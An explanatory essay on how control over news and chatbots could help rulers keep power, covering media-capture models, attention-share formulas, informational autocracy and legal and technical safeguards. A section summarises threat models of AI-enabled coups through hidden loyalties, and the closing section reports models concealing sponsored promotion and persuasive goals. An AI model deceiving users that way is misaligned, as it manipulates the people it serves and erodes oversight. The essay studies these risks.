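Control over information probably helps rulers keep power more than it helps anyone take it. A government can reward or threaten the companies that inform the public, while a challenger has to win people over first. No one is known to have gained or kept office because of a chatbot, so the argument rests on economic models, older media and a few experiments.

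### The price of silence

In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, Besley and Prat (2006) describe a government that may be good or bad. Voters can't tell which before the next election, but newspapers and broadcasters sometimes find proof that it is bad. An outlet with proof can publish it and gain an audience, or accept a reward for keeping quiet.

Say the story would earn 10 for an outlet that published it alone, and two outlets have it. If both published, they would share the audience and earn 5 each, so 5 might look like enough to buy each one's silence. But an outlet that expects its rival to keep quiet can turn down the money, publish and earn 10. The government therefore has to offer each of them 10. If silence is worth 25 to the government, it will pay 20 for two outlets but not 30 for three. Buying two of the three would be pointless, because in this model a single honest outlet informs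 every voter. The government can afford silence only if:

number of outlets × cost of silencing one ≤ value of silence

Besley and Prat measure an outlet's independence by how much it costs the government to give the owner something of value. A helpful regulation may cost the government less than it is worth to the owner. If a tariff costs the government 6 and is worth 10 to a newspaper owner who also makes cars, silencing four such owners costs only 24. Until 2003, the carmaker FIAT's group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and neither had a reputation for challenging governments.

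By this measure, AI companies may be cheap to influence. Google and Microsoft have many other businesses, and AI developers want export permits, government contracts and electricity for data centers. A chatbot company might also earn little by resisting a government, since users can't reward it for including a fact if they don't know that its rivals left it out. If the 10 in the example fell to 2, the same government could afford to silence 12 companies. But chatbots seldom uncover scandals themselves, so silencing all of them wouldn't stop a newspaper from reporting a scandal.

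Some international data fit the model. Besley and Prat compared 88 countries and found that leaders had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where the top five newspapers had more than 75% of the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also worse in the countries with concentrated markets. Besley and Prat warn that these correlations don't show cause and effect. A leader who stays in office long enough can drive independent newspapers out of business, which would produce the same pattern.

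Adding media outlets doesn't always make it more expensive for a government to silence the media. *The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) changes two of the model's assumptions. In its version, many voters don't look for political news, so a government can leave a few small outlets free without losing the election. An outlet's profits can also rise faster than its audience, for instance because advertisers pay a premium for a large audience.

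Suppose profits rise with the square of the audience, and that each of ten outlets could gain a tenth of the readers by publishing a story. By staying silent, each would give up a hundredth of what a monopoly would earn from the story. Paying all ten to stay silent would therefore cost 10 × (1/10)², or a tenth, of what it would cost to silence a monopoly. With a hundred outlets, it would cost a hundredth. *Corruption via media capture* (2016) similarly concludes that two outlets can be cheaper to buy than one if each finds it harder to expose corruption while its rival cooperates with the government.

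Trombetta and Rossignoli cite Bulgaria, where most traditional outlets were losing money in 2015 and public institutions were the biggest advertisers. They concede that there is little precise evidence on how competition affects media capture. Leaving small outlets free is also risky for a government. In Peru, a cable channel that the government hadn't bribed broadcast the video that helped bring it down. Voters may be safest when there are several outlets and each has enough money to refuse the government's.

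### One owner's share of attention

Besley and Prat's model treats voters as fully informed once anyone publishes the news. But people follow only a few sources, and some follow just one. Prat's *Media Power* (2015) therefore measures an owner's power by its share of each voter's attention to news. If someone follows four sources equally, each has a quarter of that person's attention. A source's attention share is the average of these fractions across all voters.

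A news source's attention share can differ a lot from the size of its audience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* describes a hypothetical country of 20 million people with two television channels, each watched by 10 million. The first channel's viewers have no other source of news, so its attention share is 50%. Half of the second channel's viewers also read a newspaper, and the other half use three other sources, so its share is only 18.75% and it has far less opportunity to mislead than the first channel.

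Prat defines power as the largest lead that an owner could overturn by slanting the news. Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where Do People Get Their News?*, derive a simple version. Candidate B would win a share s of the vote if all reporting were honest. An owner with attention share a then slants everything towards candidate A, and voters believe it. B's vote falls to (1 − a) × s. The owner can defeat B as long as that is less than half, which gives:

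power = a ÷ (1 − a), up to a maximum of 1

An owner with 25% of attention has a power of 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33, which means it could overturn a lead of about 33 percentage points. For example, candidate B would have won by 66.7% to 33.3%, but now gets 0.75 × 66.7%, or 50%.

That is an upper limit. It assumes that voters never correct for bias or abandon a biased source, and that the owner cares about nothing except winning. Prat also calculated a version in which only 9% of voters can be misled, based on DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate for Fox News. The same formula applies, with a multiplied by 0.09:

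| Attention share | Largest lead it could overturn if everyone can be misled | If 9% can be misled |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 25% | 33.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 50% | any lead | 4.7 points |

Prat used data from 2012 to put the upper limit for News Corp, then the owner of Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, at 22 points. In the version based on the Fox News estimate, the company had a 9% chance of being able to swing a presidential election. That figure depends heavily on one study of the 2000 election. Later research found a smaller effect for that year and a much larger one for 2008.

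The 2% row is a rough guess for ChatGPT in the United States. About 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. If chatbots got half of those people's attention, and ChatGPT got half of that, its share would be 2%. Even if everyone believed everything ChatGPT told them, it could overturn at most a two-point lead.

The true figure could be higher, depending on what counts as a source. Someone who reads a chatbot's summary of a newspaper article gets news from both, but whoever controls the chatbot has final control over what the reader sees. Prat counted news aggregators such as Google News as separate sources, and noted that they could influence readers by changing their algorithms. If most people read the news through one company's summaries, its attention share could approach 50% even with hundreds of newspapers still in business.

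Some voters would be more exposed than others. Kennedy and Prat found that older people, low earners and people who hadn't gone to college tend to use fewer news sources. A source with a small share of national attention may be almost the only one some of them use.

### Are rival chatbots independent of each other?

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have different owners, and together they receive 93% of visits to the seven largest chatbots. Whether they count as three separate sources of information depends on what they have in common.

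If chatbots all slanted their answers the same way, they would be far more powerful together than any one of them alone. A chatbot with 15% of attention could overturn a lead of about 18 points acting alone, while three of them acting as a bloc, with 45%, could overturn a lead of 82 points, again assuming that everyone can be misled. Prat's method allows for such blocs, but deciding who belongs to one takes judgment.

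Chatbots that share a supplier can become more like a single source. Many chatbots rely on a search engine for recent news. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas* warns that if Google demoted a publisher to the second page of its results, the publisher could also disappear from the answers of any chatbot that relies on Google. In the earlier example, a government that wanted to hide a story would then need to pay or threaten one supplier instead of three chatbot companies.

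According to the Institute, OpenAI asked to use Google's search index for ChatGPT, and Google refused. This made answers less accurate. In October 2025, a month after the assassination of the American political commentator Charlie Kirk, Gemini described the killing correctly, while ChatGPT and Claude answered as if he were still alive. The Institute wants Google to supply its index to rivals on fair terms. That would give their users fresher news, but it would also make more chatbots depend on one company's ranking.

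Nobody can easily use shared training data to hide a particular story, but it can give every chatbot the same slant. For example, all nine models in one audit described Chinese leaders more favorably in Chinese than in English. A user who checks one chatbot against another would find agreement and might mistake it for confirmation. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) also warns that people who rely on models that companies have tuned in similar ways may express a narrower range of ideas in public.

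A shared regulator is the most direct threat to chatbots' independence from one another. China's rules apply to every chatbot that serves its public, so the government can order all of them to comply and suspend any that refuse, without paying each company to stay silent. A Chinese user who consults ten domestic chatbots may therefore be relying on a single source for some political questions.

American chatbots don't all favor the same party. In October 2026, a GPT model mostly picked Democrats when forced to choose between candidates, while Grok mostly picked Republicans. Where chatbots share suppliers, users can still get information elsewhere, such as from a newspaper. Ten chatbots probably amount to more than one independent source but fewer than ten, and the number depends on the question.

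### Rulers who manage their reputation

The two models explain how someone might hide a scandal or win an election, but staying in power for decades takes more than that. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that many modern autocrats stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent. They hold elections, avoid mass killing and hide the repression they use. Examples include Vladimir Putin's early rule in Russia, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Viktor Orbán in Hungary.

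Guriev and Treisman collected data on rulers who took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years in a country that was not a democracy. Of those who started in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who started in the 2000s. The share who had held more than 1,000 political prisoners at once fell from 59% for rulers who started in the 1970s to 16% for those who started in the 2000s.

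Rulers may have a selfish reason to limit political killings. Among rulers with no recorded political killings, 36% died, went to prison or fled into exile within a year of leaving office, compared with 86% of those with more than 10,000 killings a year.

*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) assumes that a small, educated elite knows how badly the ruler governs and that most other people don't. International polls support this assumption. In authoritarian countries, highly educated people tend to be more critical of the government than others and more aware of censorship, while in democracies they tend to be more approving. In the theory, a ruler can pay the elite to keep quiet, censor the media that carry its criticism, or drown out that criticism with propaganda. People also judge by their own living standards, so a ruler can't easily persuade them that a deep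 recession is a boom.

A chatbot could help such a ruler, because people may ask it questions they would otherwise ask a well-informed friend. If it tells a shopkeeper that prices are rising because of foreign speculators, the shopkeeper may never hear economists' criticism. An independent chatbot could have the opposite effect by explaining the government's budget to people who don't know an economist they could ask.

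The data show that autocrats became less violent, but they don't prove that managing information kept them in office. They leave out rulers who fell within five years, so they can't show whether those who managed information lasted longer. Guriev and Treisman also attribute part of the decline in violence to rising education and the international human rights movement. And rulers can return to force, as Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, did after the 2016 coup attempt, when his government detained tens of thousands of people.

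### Hiding how many people agree

A government can also prevent opposition without improving anyone's opinion of it. Suppose 600 people in a town want the mayor to resign, and each would join a protest if at least 300 others were coming. If they all know how many agree, they protest. But if each thinks only 100 agree, they all stay home, and the lack of a protest seems to confirm what they thought.

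This may be why China's censors and chatbots are stricter about organizing than about criticism.

Chatbots may make other people's opinions harder to see, even if nobody plans it. On social media, people can see how many others liked a post and what they replied. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so a thousand people can complain to it about the same mayor without learning of each other. But the company can see all thousand complaints, and a government that demanded its records could learn how many opponents it had and who they were.

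Nobody has measured whether this prevents protests. People still talk to their neighbors, join group chats and read polls, and in most countries chatbots are far from replacing any of these. There is much better evidence that governments want to stop people organizing than that chatbots could do this for them.

### Seizing power with more capable AI

Some researchers worry about a faster route to power, in which a small group could use AI to seize control, even in an established democracy. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* summarizes a 2025 report on this risk by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report focuses on future systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. The danger would come from AI workers loyal only to a leader, from hidden loyalties that are hard to detect, and from a few people having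 exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

Most rulers need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, which is one reason they care what people think. If machines did those jobs, a ruler could ignore public opinion more safely. Control over what the public reads is therefore not central to this argument and may matter less in it.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) includes another route in its summary of Davidson's views: an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their own power. Slanted information has a clearer use here, because the leader still needs the public to tolerate each step, such as ignoring a court or postponing an election. A chatbot that calmly explained why the step was legal might delay resistance for the few days that mattered. This scenario is a guess, since no such case exists.

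*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower process that nobody has to plan. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues summarize it as people losing collective influence while AI takes over more of the economy, culture and government. They also argue that democratic governments listen to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and participation, so citizens lose bargaining power as AI replaces both. The main cause of this loss would be that governments no longer needed citizens, but control over information would make it worse by making it harder for people to notice the loss or agree on a response.

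AI already helps governments control people in other ways. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) studied six systems used in surveillance, policing and military targeting, including license-plate readers in the United States and a policing platform in China. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, such as safeguards that officials could ignore. None of the six was a chatbot, so the study is evidence about surveillance and force, not persuasion.

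### The students who didn't look

All of these theories assume that controlling information changes what people know and do. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with university students in Beijing, where the government blocks many foreign news sites. Between 2015 and 2017, they gave a randomly chosen group 18 months of free access to software for getting past the block. During the first four months, they also encouraged some of these students to read foreign news, first with newsletters and then with quizzes that offered small cash prizes. The number of students in the study is 1,800 in the 2018 draft and about 1,400 in *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the published version by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

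Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students never used the software, and fewer than 5% of those without encouragement used it to read foreign news. Encouraged students went from spending almost no time on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* to spending 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

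Chen and Yang found that the students had underestimated how useful foreign news would be and came to trust it more once they had read some. They conclude that fear was probably not what had kept the students from reading it.

Reading it changed their opinions. The exposed students knew more about censored events, reported 21% less trust in the government and were more pessimistic about the economy. They were also 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. Across all the measures combined, the typical exposed student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th, which was a modest but lasting change.

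The news didn't spread far. When a student who read foreign news learned about a censored event, a roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang used this figure to simulate the whole student population. In the simulation, giving many more students free access hardly weakened censorship, but encouraging all of them to read foreign news eventually informed nearly everyone.

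These students had free access to the *New York Times* and most ignored it, which casts serious doubt on the idea that one honest outlet is enough. A controller may not need to silence every source if people rarely leave the one they normally use. Yang drew a lesson for opponents of censorship, telling the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look."

A chatbot could do that without being asked. A student who asks why the stock market fell might get an answer that mentions a censored banking scandal, without having to look for foreign news. Whoever controls the chatbot could just as easily have it leave the scandal out. The experiment didn't test either possibility, and it measured opinions and plans, not protests. Students at Beijing universities are also unusually well educated, so other people might react differently.

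### The case for doubt

Sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier hold that people resist mass persuasion, and that propaganda mostly works as a signal of its sponsor's strength. The first claim dates back at least to 1944, when the American Historical Association's wartime pamphlet *What Is Propaganda?* warned readers not to overrate propaganda, because it works only on people who already want to hear it.

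A good deal of evidence supports the sceptics. Prat cites a study of American newspapers from 1869 to 2004 that ruled out even moderate effects on party vote shares when partisan papers opened or closed. Nazi radio reduced support for the regime in some towns. Chatbots can shift opinions in a single conversation, but most of the shift fades within months, and eight weeks of covert argument had very little effect.

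The idea that propaganda is a signal explains why governments keep producing slogans that nobody seems to believe. A ruler who can put the same slogan on every wall and channel shows that resistance is unlikely to succeed. If propaganda works this way, a chatbot that openly refused to criticize the president would send the signal much better than a secretly slanted one, because people can't be intimidated by something they haven't noticed.

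Control over information can do harm even if both arguments are right. Intimidated people stay at home, just as people do in the town where everyone underestimates the opposition. And people who can resist a bad argument can still miss a fact that is kept from them. Chen and Yang's students knew something about censorship but couldn't fully correct for it, because people who know that the news is incomplete still don't know what is missing. The sceptics give strong reasons to doubt that a chatbot could turn a country's convinced democrats into supporters of a dictator, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could keep a scandal from people who would have cared.

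### From a slanted answer to lasting power

For a chatbot to keep someone in power, several things have to happen in turn, and the evidence gets weaker along the way:

| Step | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A controller slants or withholds answers | Changes to Grok's prompts, China's rules | Documented |
| Users don't look elsewhere | The Beijing experiment | Good for those students, indirect for chatbots |
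| Users' beliefs change | Experiments with chatbots | Strong for open argument, weak for hidden argument |
| Enough people vote or protest differently | Studies of radio and television | Good for broadcasting, untested for chatbots |
| The ruler stays longer as a result | Comparison of 88 countries | Correlation only |
| AI makes the ruler's power permanent | Arguments about future systems | Conjecture |

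The steps could also reinforce each other, so a small effect on votes could have a disproportionately large effect on political power. A candidate who wins a very close election with the help of a friendly AI company gains influence over regulators, contracts and perhaps a public broadcaster. That influence makes it easier to pressure another company and to win the next election.

Silvio Berlusconi already owned television channels in Italy, and he gained control of public television when he won office. He still lost the elections of 1996 and 2006, because Italy had courts, newspapers and an opposition that he didn't control.

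## Which safeguards limit abuse, and how well do they work?

No current safeguard reliably stops a chatbot's owner from secretly slanting its political answers. In experiments, warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them cut its influence by up to about half, but an owner who is secretly manipulating users won't warn them. The law deals better with hidden advertising than with hidden political influence. Competition makes a slant easier to escape, and outside audits make it easier to detect. Companies can also make promises, but they can change them later.

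### Telling users

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. In the week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether knowing this makes people harder to persuade. In the study, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot from "a campaign promoting this policy". The chatbot had instructions to argue with facts and hide its aim.

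A chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in a group that saw no notice, and by 13.1 points in a group that saw the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. The shift was 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue for and that it would hide its aim.

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, at least 98% knew they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label later remembered seeing one. People who saw the instructions argued back more. They also thought worse of the campaign and favored stronger penalties for it, which gives even an honest campaign a reason not to disclose the instructions voluntarily.

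A more general warning can be given without knowing a particular chatbot's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasize one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut persuasion by an average of 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. The warnings had no significant effect on participants' overall trust in generative AI.

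The 48% figure is an average of percentages. Measured in points, people without a warning changed their opinion by about 8.4, and warnings reduced that change by about 2, or roughly a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so it is more certain that warnings help than how much they help.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds. Beforehand, some people read that its training text leaned towards the party they opposed. Others also saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. In this group, Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his $1 million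 gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

| What people learned before or during the chat | Change in persuasion | Source |
|---|---|---|
| This is an AI | No clear change | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| This is an AI, and these are its instructions | About −50% | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| Chatbots can have motives and may argue one side | −46% | Orchinik and Rand |
| AI may be biased, although its designers try to prevent it | No clear change | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
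| ChatGPT's training text favors the other party | −23% | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| The same, plus Altman's links to that party | −28% | DiGiuseppe and Robison |

The warnings that worked gave people a reason to suspect a motive or a hostile slant. The notice about general bias described an honest mistake that designers were trying to fix, and people seem to have taken it that way. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different topics and models.

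Warnings can also protect false beliefs. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, 34% of people without a warning gave up their misconception completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. A politician who calls every chatbot biased gives much the same warning, and could use it to keep supporters from believing accurate criticism.

Someone who secretly manipulates users won't disclose it, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could show people the chatbot's instructions because they had written them. A school or a regulator could give the general warning without a company's help, but every chatbot in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was trying to persuade, so they didn't test how the warning affects trust in chatbots that aren't. Nobody knows whether people who saw the warning every day would get better at recognizing slanted answers, start to doubt honest ones or stop reading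 it. "Sponsored" labels on products have proved easy to overlook.

### European law

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation outright. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from a German regulator, lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
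3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behavior.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the distortion, which is useful because outsiders can rarely prove intent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

The fourth condition, significant harm, is the main obstacle. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the official guidelines recognize financial, physical and psychological harm. A chatbot that pushes payday loans on someone in debt could well cause significant financial harm. But if a chatbot secretly moves undecided voters two points towards a candidate, the voters it swayed may have suffered none of these harms. The Forum gives political targeting as an example of something that could affect people significantly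 without causing them significant harm. The ban also excludes ordinary persuasion, and a company could argue that a one-sided answer made of true facts counts as ordinary persuasion.

The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, but the rules for enforcing it applied only from August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission supervises AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines, while national authorities supervise most others. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) warns that this division could make enforcement uneven.

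The Digital Services Act (DSA) is better suited to elections. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to elections, so a regulator doesn't have to identify a voter who was harmed. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be classified this way (Hajdari 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

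OpenAI must also undergo independent audits, publish an archive of its ads and give approved researchers data they need to study these risks, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right of access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. Its classification is based on its web search, which has about 159 million users in the EU, but many of ChatGPT's answers don't involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. The Commission hasn't decided whether it does. Companies also write their own risk assessments and pay their auditors, so outside researchers' right of access may prove the most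 valuable part of the rules.

The Commission enforces the DSA, but slowly. In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data and for keeping an inadequate ad archive. A similar delay would leave enough time for a slanted chatbot to influence an election.

The EU regulation on political advertising deals with an older kind of influence. It requires political ads to carry a label, the sponsor's name and an explanation of any targeting based on personal data. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that it doesn't govern chatbots, but they see it as a better model than the "AI-generated" label because people learn who wants to influence them. However, Google and Meta called the rules unworkable and stopped carrying political ads in the EU in 2025, so campaigns lost a lawful way to reach voters.

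The European Media Freedom Act, most of which took effect in August 2025, is meant to limit media capture. Governments must protect the independence of public broadcasters and publish what they spend on advertising in each outlet, which makes it harder to reward friendly owners quietly. The act also requires very large platforms to warn recognized news outlets and hear their response before removing their content. This requirement doesn't apply to search engines, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT, which is classified as one.

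### American law and free speech

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which gives companies' public promises some legal force. If OpenAI sold places in ChatGPT's answers while promising that ads don't influence them, the FTC would have a strong case. The law is much less effective against political slant, because an answer that favors a senator usually doesn't promote a product or service.

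A company that advertised its chatbot as neutral while secretly slanting it might still be deceiving customers. But to prove this, officials would have to decide what a neutral answer is. In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbots that had reportedly ranked Trump worst among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might have broken the state's consumer protection law. A ranking of presidents is mostly a matter of opinion, so Bailey was using a law against cheating customers to challenge a political judgment.

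The main danger in letting a government police bias is that an official can use the threat of an investigation to make a company's chatbot more favorable to the official's party. The official doesn't need to win in court, because the company can avoid the expense of an investigation by complying. The power also passes to whoever wins the next election. The US had a similar rule for broadcasters until 1987, the "fairness doctrine," which required stations to cover controversial issues and present opposing views. In the 1960s, Democratic operatives organized complaints under it to wear down conservative radio programs.

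The First Amendment blocks most such laws. In 2014 a federal court dismissed a lawsuit by New York activists against the Chinese search engine Baidu, which had left their pro-democracy writing out of its results in the United States. The judge ruled that Baidu's choice of what to show was protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court said that a state can't interfere with a platform's selection of posts just to create what it considers a better balance of views.

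Neither case was about chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to rule, at an early stage of a lawsuit, that a chatbot's output is speech. If courts eventually decide that it is, the right to free speech will prevent a president from ordering Grok to be friendlier, but it will also protect Elon Musk when he orders Grok to be more conservative.

Requiring companies to disclose the instructions they give their chatbots and to open their systems to researchers seems safer than giving officials power over the answers. Officials could apply that power to every chatbot at once, whereas disclosure rules don't require them to decide which answer is fair. Even these rules could face a challenge in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak.

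### More competitors, more answers

Competition gives users somewhere else to go when a company abuses its position. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, banned the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or Gemini. He also ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

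Google is still allowed to pay to be the default search engine, but Judge Mehta later limited those contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to suspend its obligation to share search data during the appeal. The Justice Department appealed in February. A separate EU decision in July 2026 also requires Google to share search data. According to Search Engine Journal, chatbots with search functions can qualify to receive that data if they meet the legal definition of a search engine.

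These remedies should make it easier to build a good competitor, but they don't restrict what Google or anyone else may show. Giving users a choice of search engine may also change little by itself. Google has offered one to new Android users in Europe since 2020, and the great majority of Europeans still use Google.

Ball and Hackemann also want more competition between AI models. Open-weight models, which others can download and retrain, are especially useful here because anyone with suitable hardware can run one without the developer's system prompt. But few people will do this, and an unmodified model still has any slant from its training. Open weights also help manipulators, since a campaign can cheaply make a small open model more persuasive.

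Another idea is to show people several answers at once. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier research, proposes a chatbot that presents several personas side by side, each with a different perspective. Someone asking about rent control might see answers from tenant, landlord and economist personas. This could restore some of the comparison that a list of search results allows.

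Showing answers from three personas would do little against a dishonest owner, because the personas would normally all run on the same model. The owner could give the landlord persona the better arguments or leave the same fact out of all three answers. Showing answers from rival companies' models would be a stronger safeguard. If two of three models mentioned a scandal, readers could notice that the third had left it out. But a slant that all three models had learned from similar training text would remain hidden.

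Nobody has shown that either design protects people from political manipulation. The nearest evidence comes from the rigged search engine, where alternating the two candidates' pages removed the effect of the ranking. Companies may also have little reason to offer such a product. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted overly agreeable chatbots more than others.

Having several models to choose from is of limited use if they all summarize the same few newspapers. Şimşek therefore argues that governments should treat independent news as public infrastructure and consider subsidies, levies or a duty for AI products to link to publishers. Subsidies are risky because a government that pays newspapers can threaten to stop. A duty to link gives officials less influence over particular outlets, but few people click on the links.

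### Inspecting the systems

When companies publish their chatbots' system prompts, it is easier to study how those prompts steer answers. The New York Times, for example, used xAI's past prompts to trace changes in Grok's answers. But a published prompt doesn't show what happened in training, and a company could run a different prompt from the one it publishes.

Audits can measure what a system does without relying on the company's account of it. Most auditors can only send inputs and record outputs, because companies treat their algorithms and user data as trade secrets. Systems that adapt to each user are particularly hard to audit this way. If older users see more conservative posts, the system may be responding to their age or to what they clicked on in the past.

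Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separated these explanations with 1,120 accounts on X, each run by a language model. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and surveys of political types. The 80 accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions for deciding what to like and whom to follow, but some displayed a different age, gender or location. In simplified form, the effect of age is then:

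effect of age = average result when the account shows one age − average result when it shows another, with the same persona

X showed the accounts more than 200,000 posts in the 24 days after polls opened on the day of the 2024 presidential election. Its algorithmic feed contained more toxic and right-leaning material than its chronological feed, and it showed right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts. Changing the displayed age, gender or location made little difference on average, but it affected some personas in different directions. An audit of averages alone would have missed these effects.

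The same method could test whether a chatbot treats an undecided voter in one state differently from an otherwise identical voter in another. But a language model playing a retired teacher may not behave like a real one, and a company that recognizes the test accounts could show them something harmless. Websites' terms also often forbid automated accounts. Morosini and colleagues relied on a 2018 US court decision about researchers who break such terms, and took advice from a law clinic. Like other outside audits, this method can't prove intent.

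Researchers with access to internal records could check which instructions a company used on a given day and whether it changed them for certain users. The EU's Digital Services Act may eventually give researchers access to some of these records for ChatGPT. Outside researchers in the United States have no comparable general right of access.

### Promises that companies can change

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, rules out using them to manipulate people on a large scale or to erode participation in civic life. Anthropic's constitution, which the company uses to train Claude, covers manipulation in more detail. It says Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and should take it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them. Businesses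 that build on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but they may not turn it against its users' basic interests.

Under the constitution, Claude is also supposed to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Someone seizing power once needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who might have refused, and Claude is supposed to act like one of them. If this training works, it restores some of the protection that is lost when a few employees can change what a chatbot tells everyone.

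The evidence that such training works is mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never promoted payday lenders to people in financial trouble, and GPT-5.2 usually refused to argue for a conspiracy theory when its instructions required accuracy. But models from both companies followed instructions to sell sponsored books while concealing that they were doing so. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra argued for its assigned policies under instructions not to reveal its goal. That was a controlled study rather than mass manipulation, and models may have good reasons to help with research. Still, these results are discouraging for anyone relying on models to recognize and refuse manipulative instructions.

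The companies can also amend these documents whenever they like. OpenAI's first framework for severe risks, published in 2023, listed persuasion among four dangers to measure before releasing a model. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list, saying it would handle the problem through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI made this decision alone, though it may be a sensible division of work. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company says some specialized models don't fully fit it.

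Public promises are still useful. Employees can cite them when a manager asks for a slanted answer, and journalists and regulators can check whether the company keeps them. In the United States, a company that secretly broke its promise might be deceiving its customers, but one that openly changed the promise first would be much harder to sue. Boards and controlling shareholders can object to such a change, but they may be the ones who want it.
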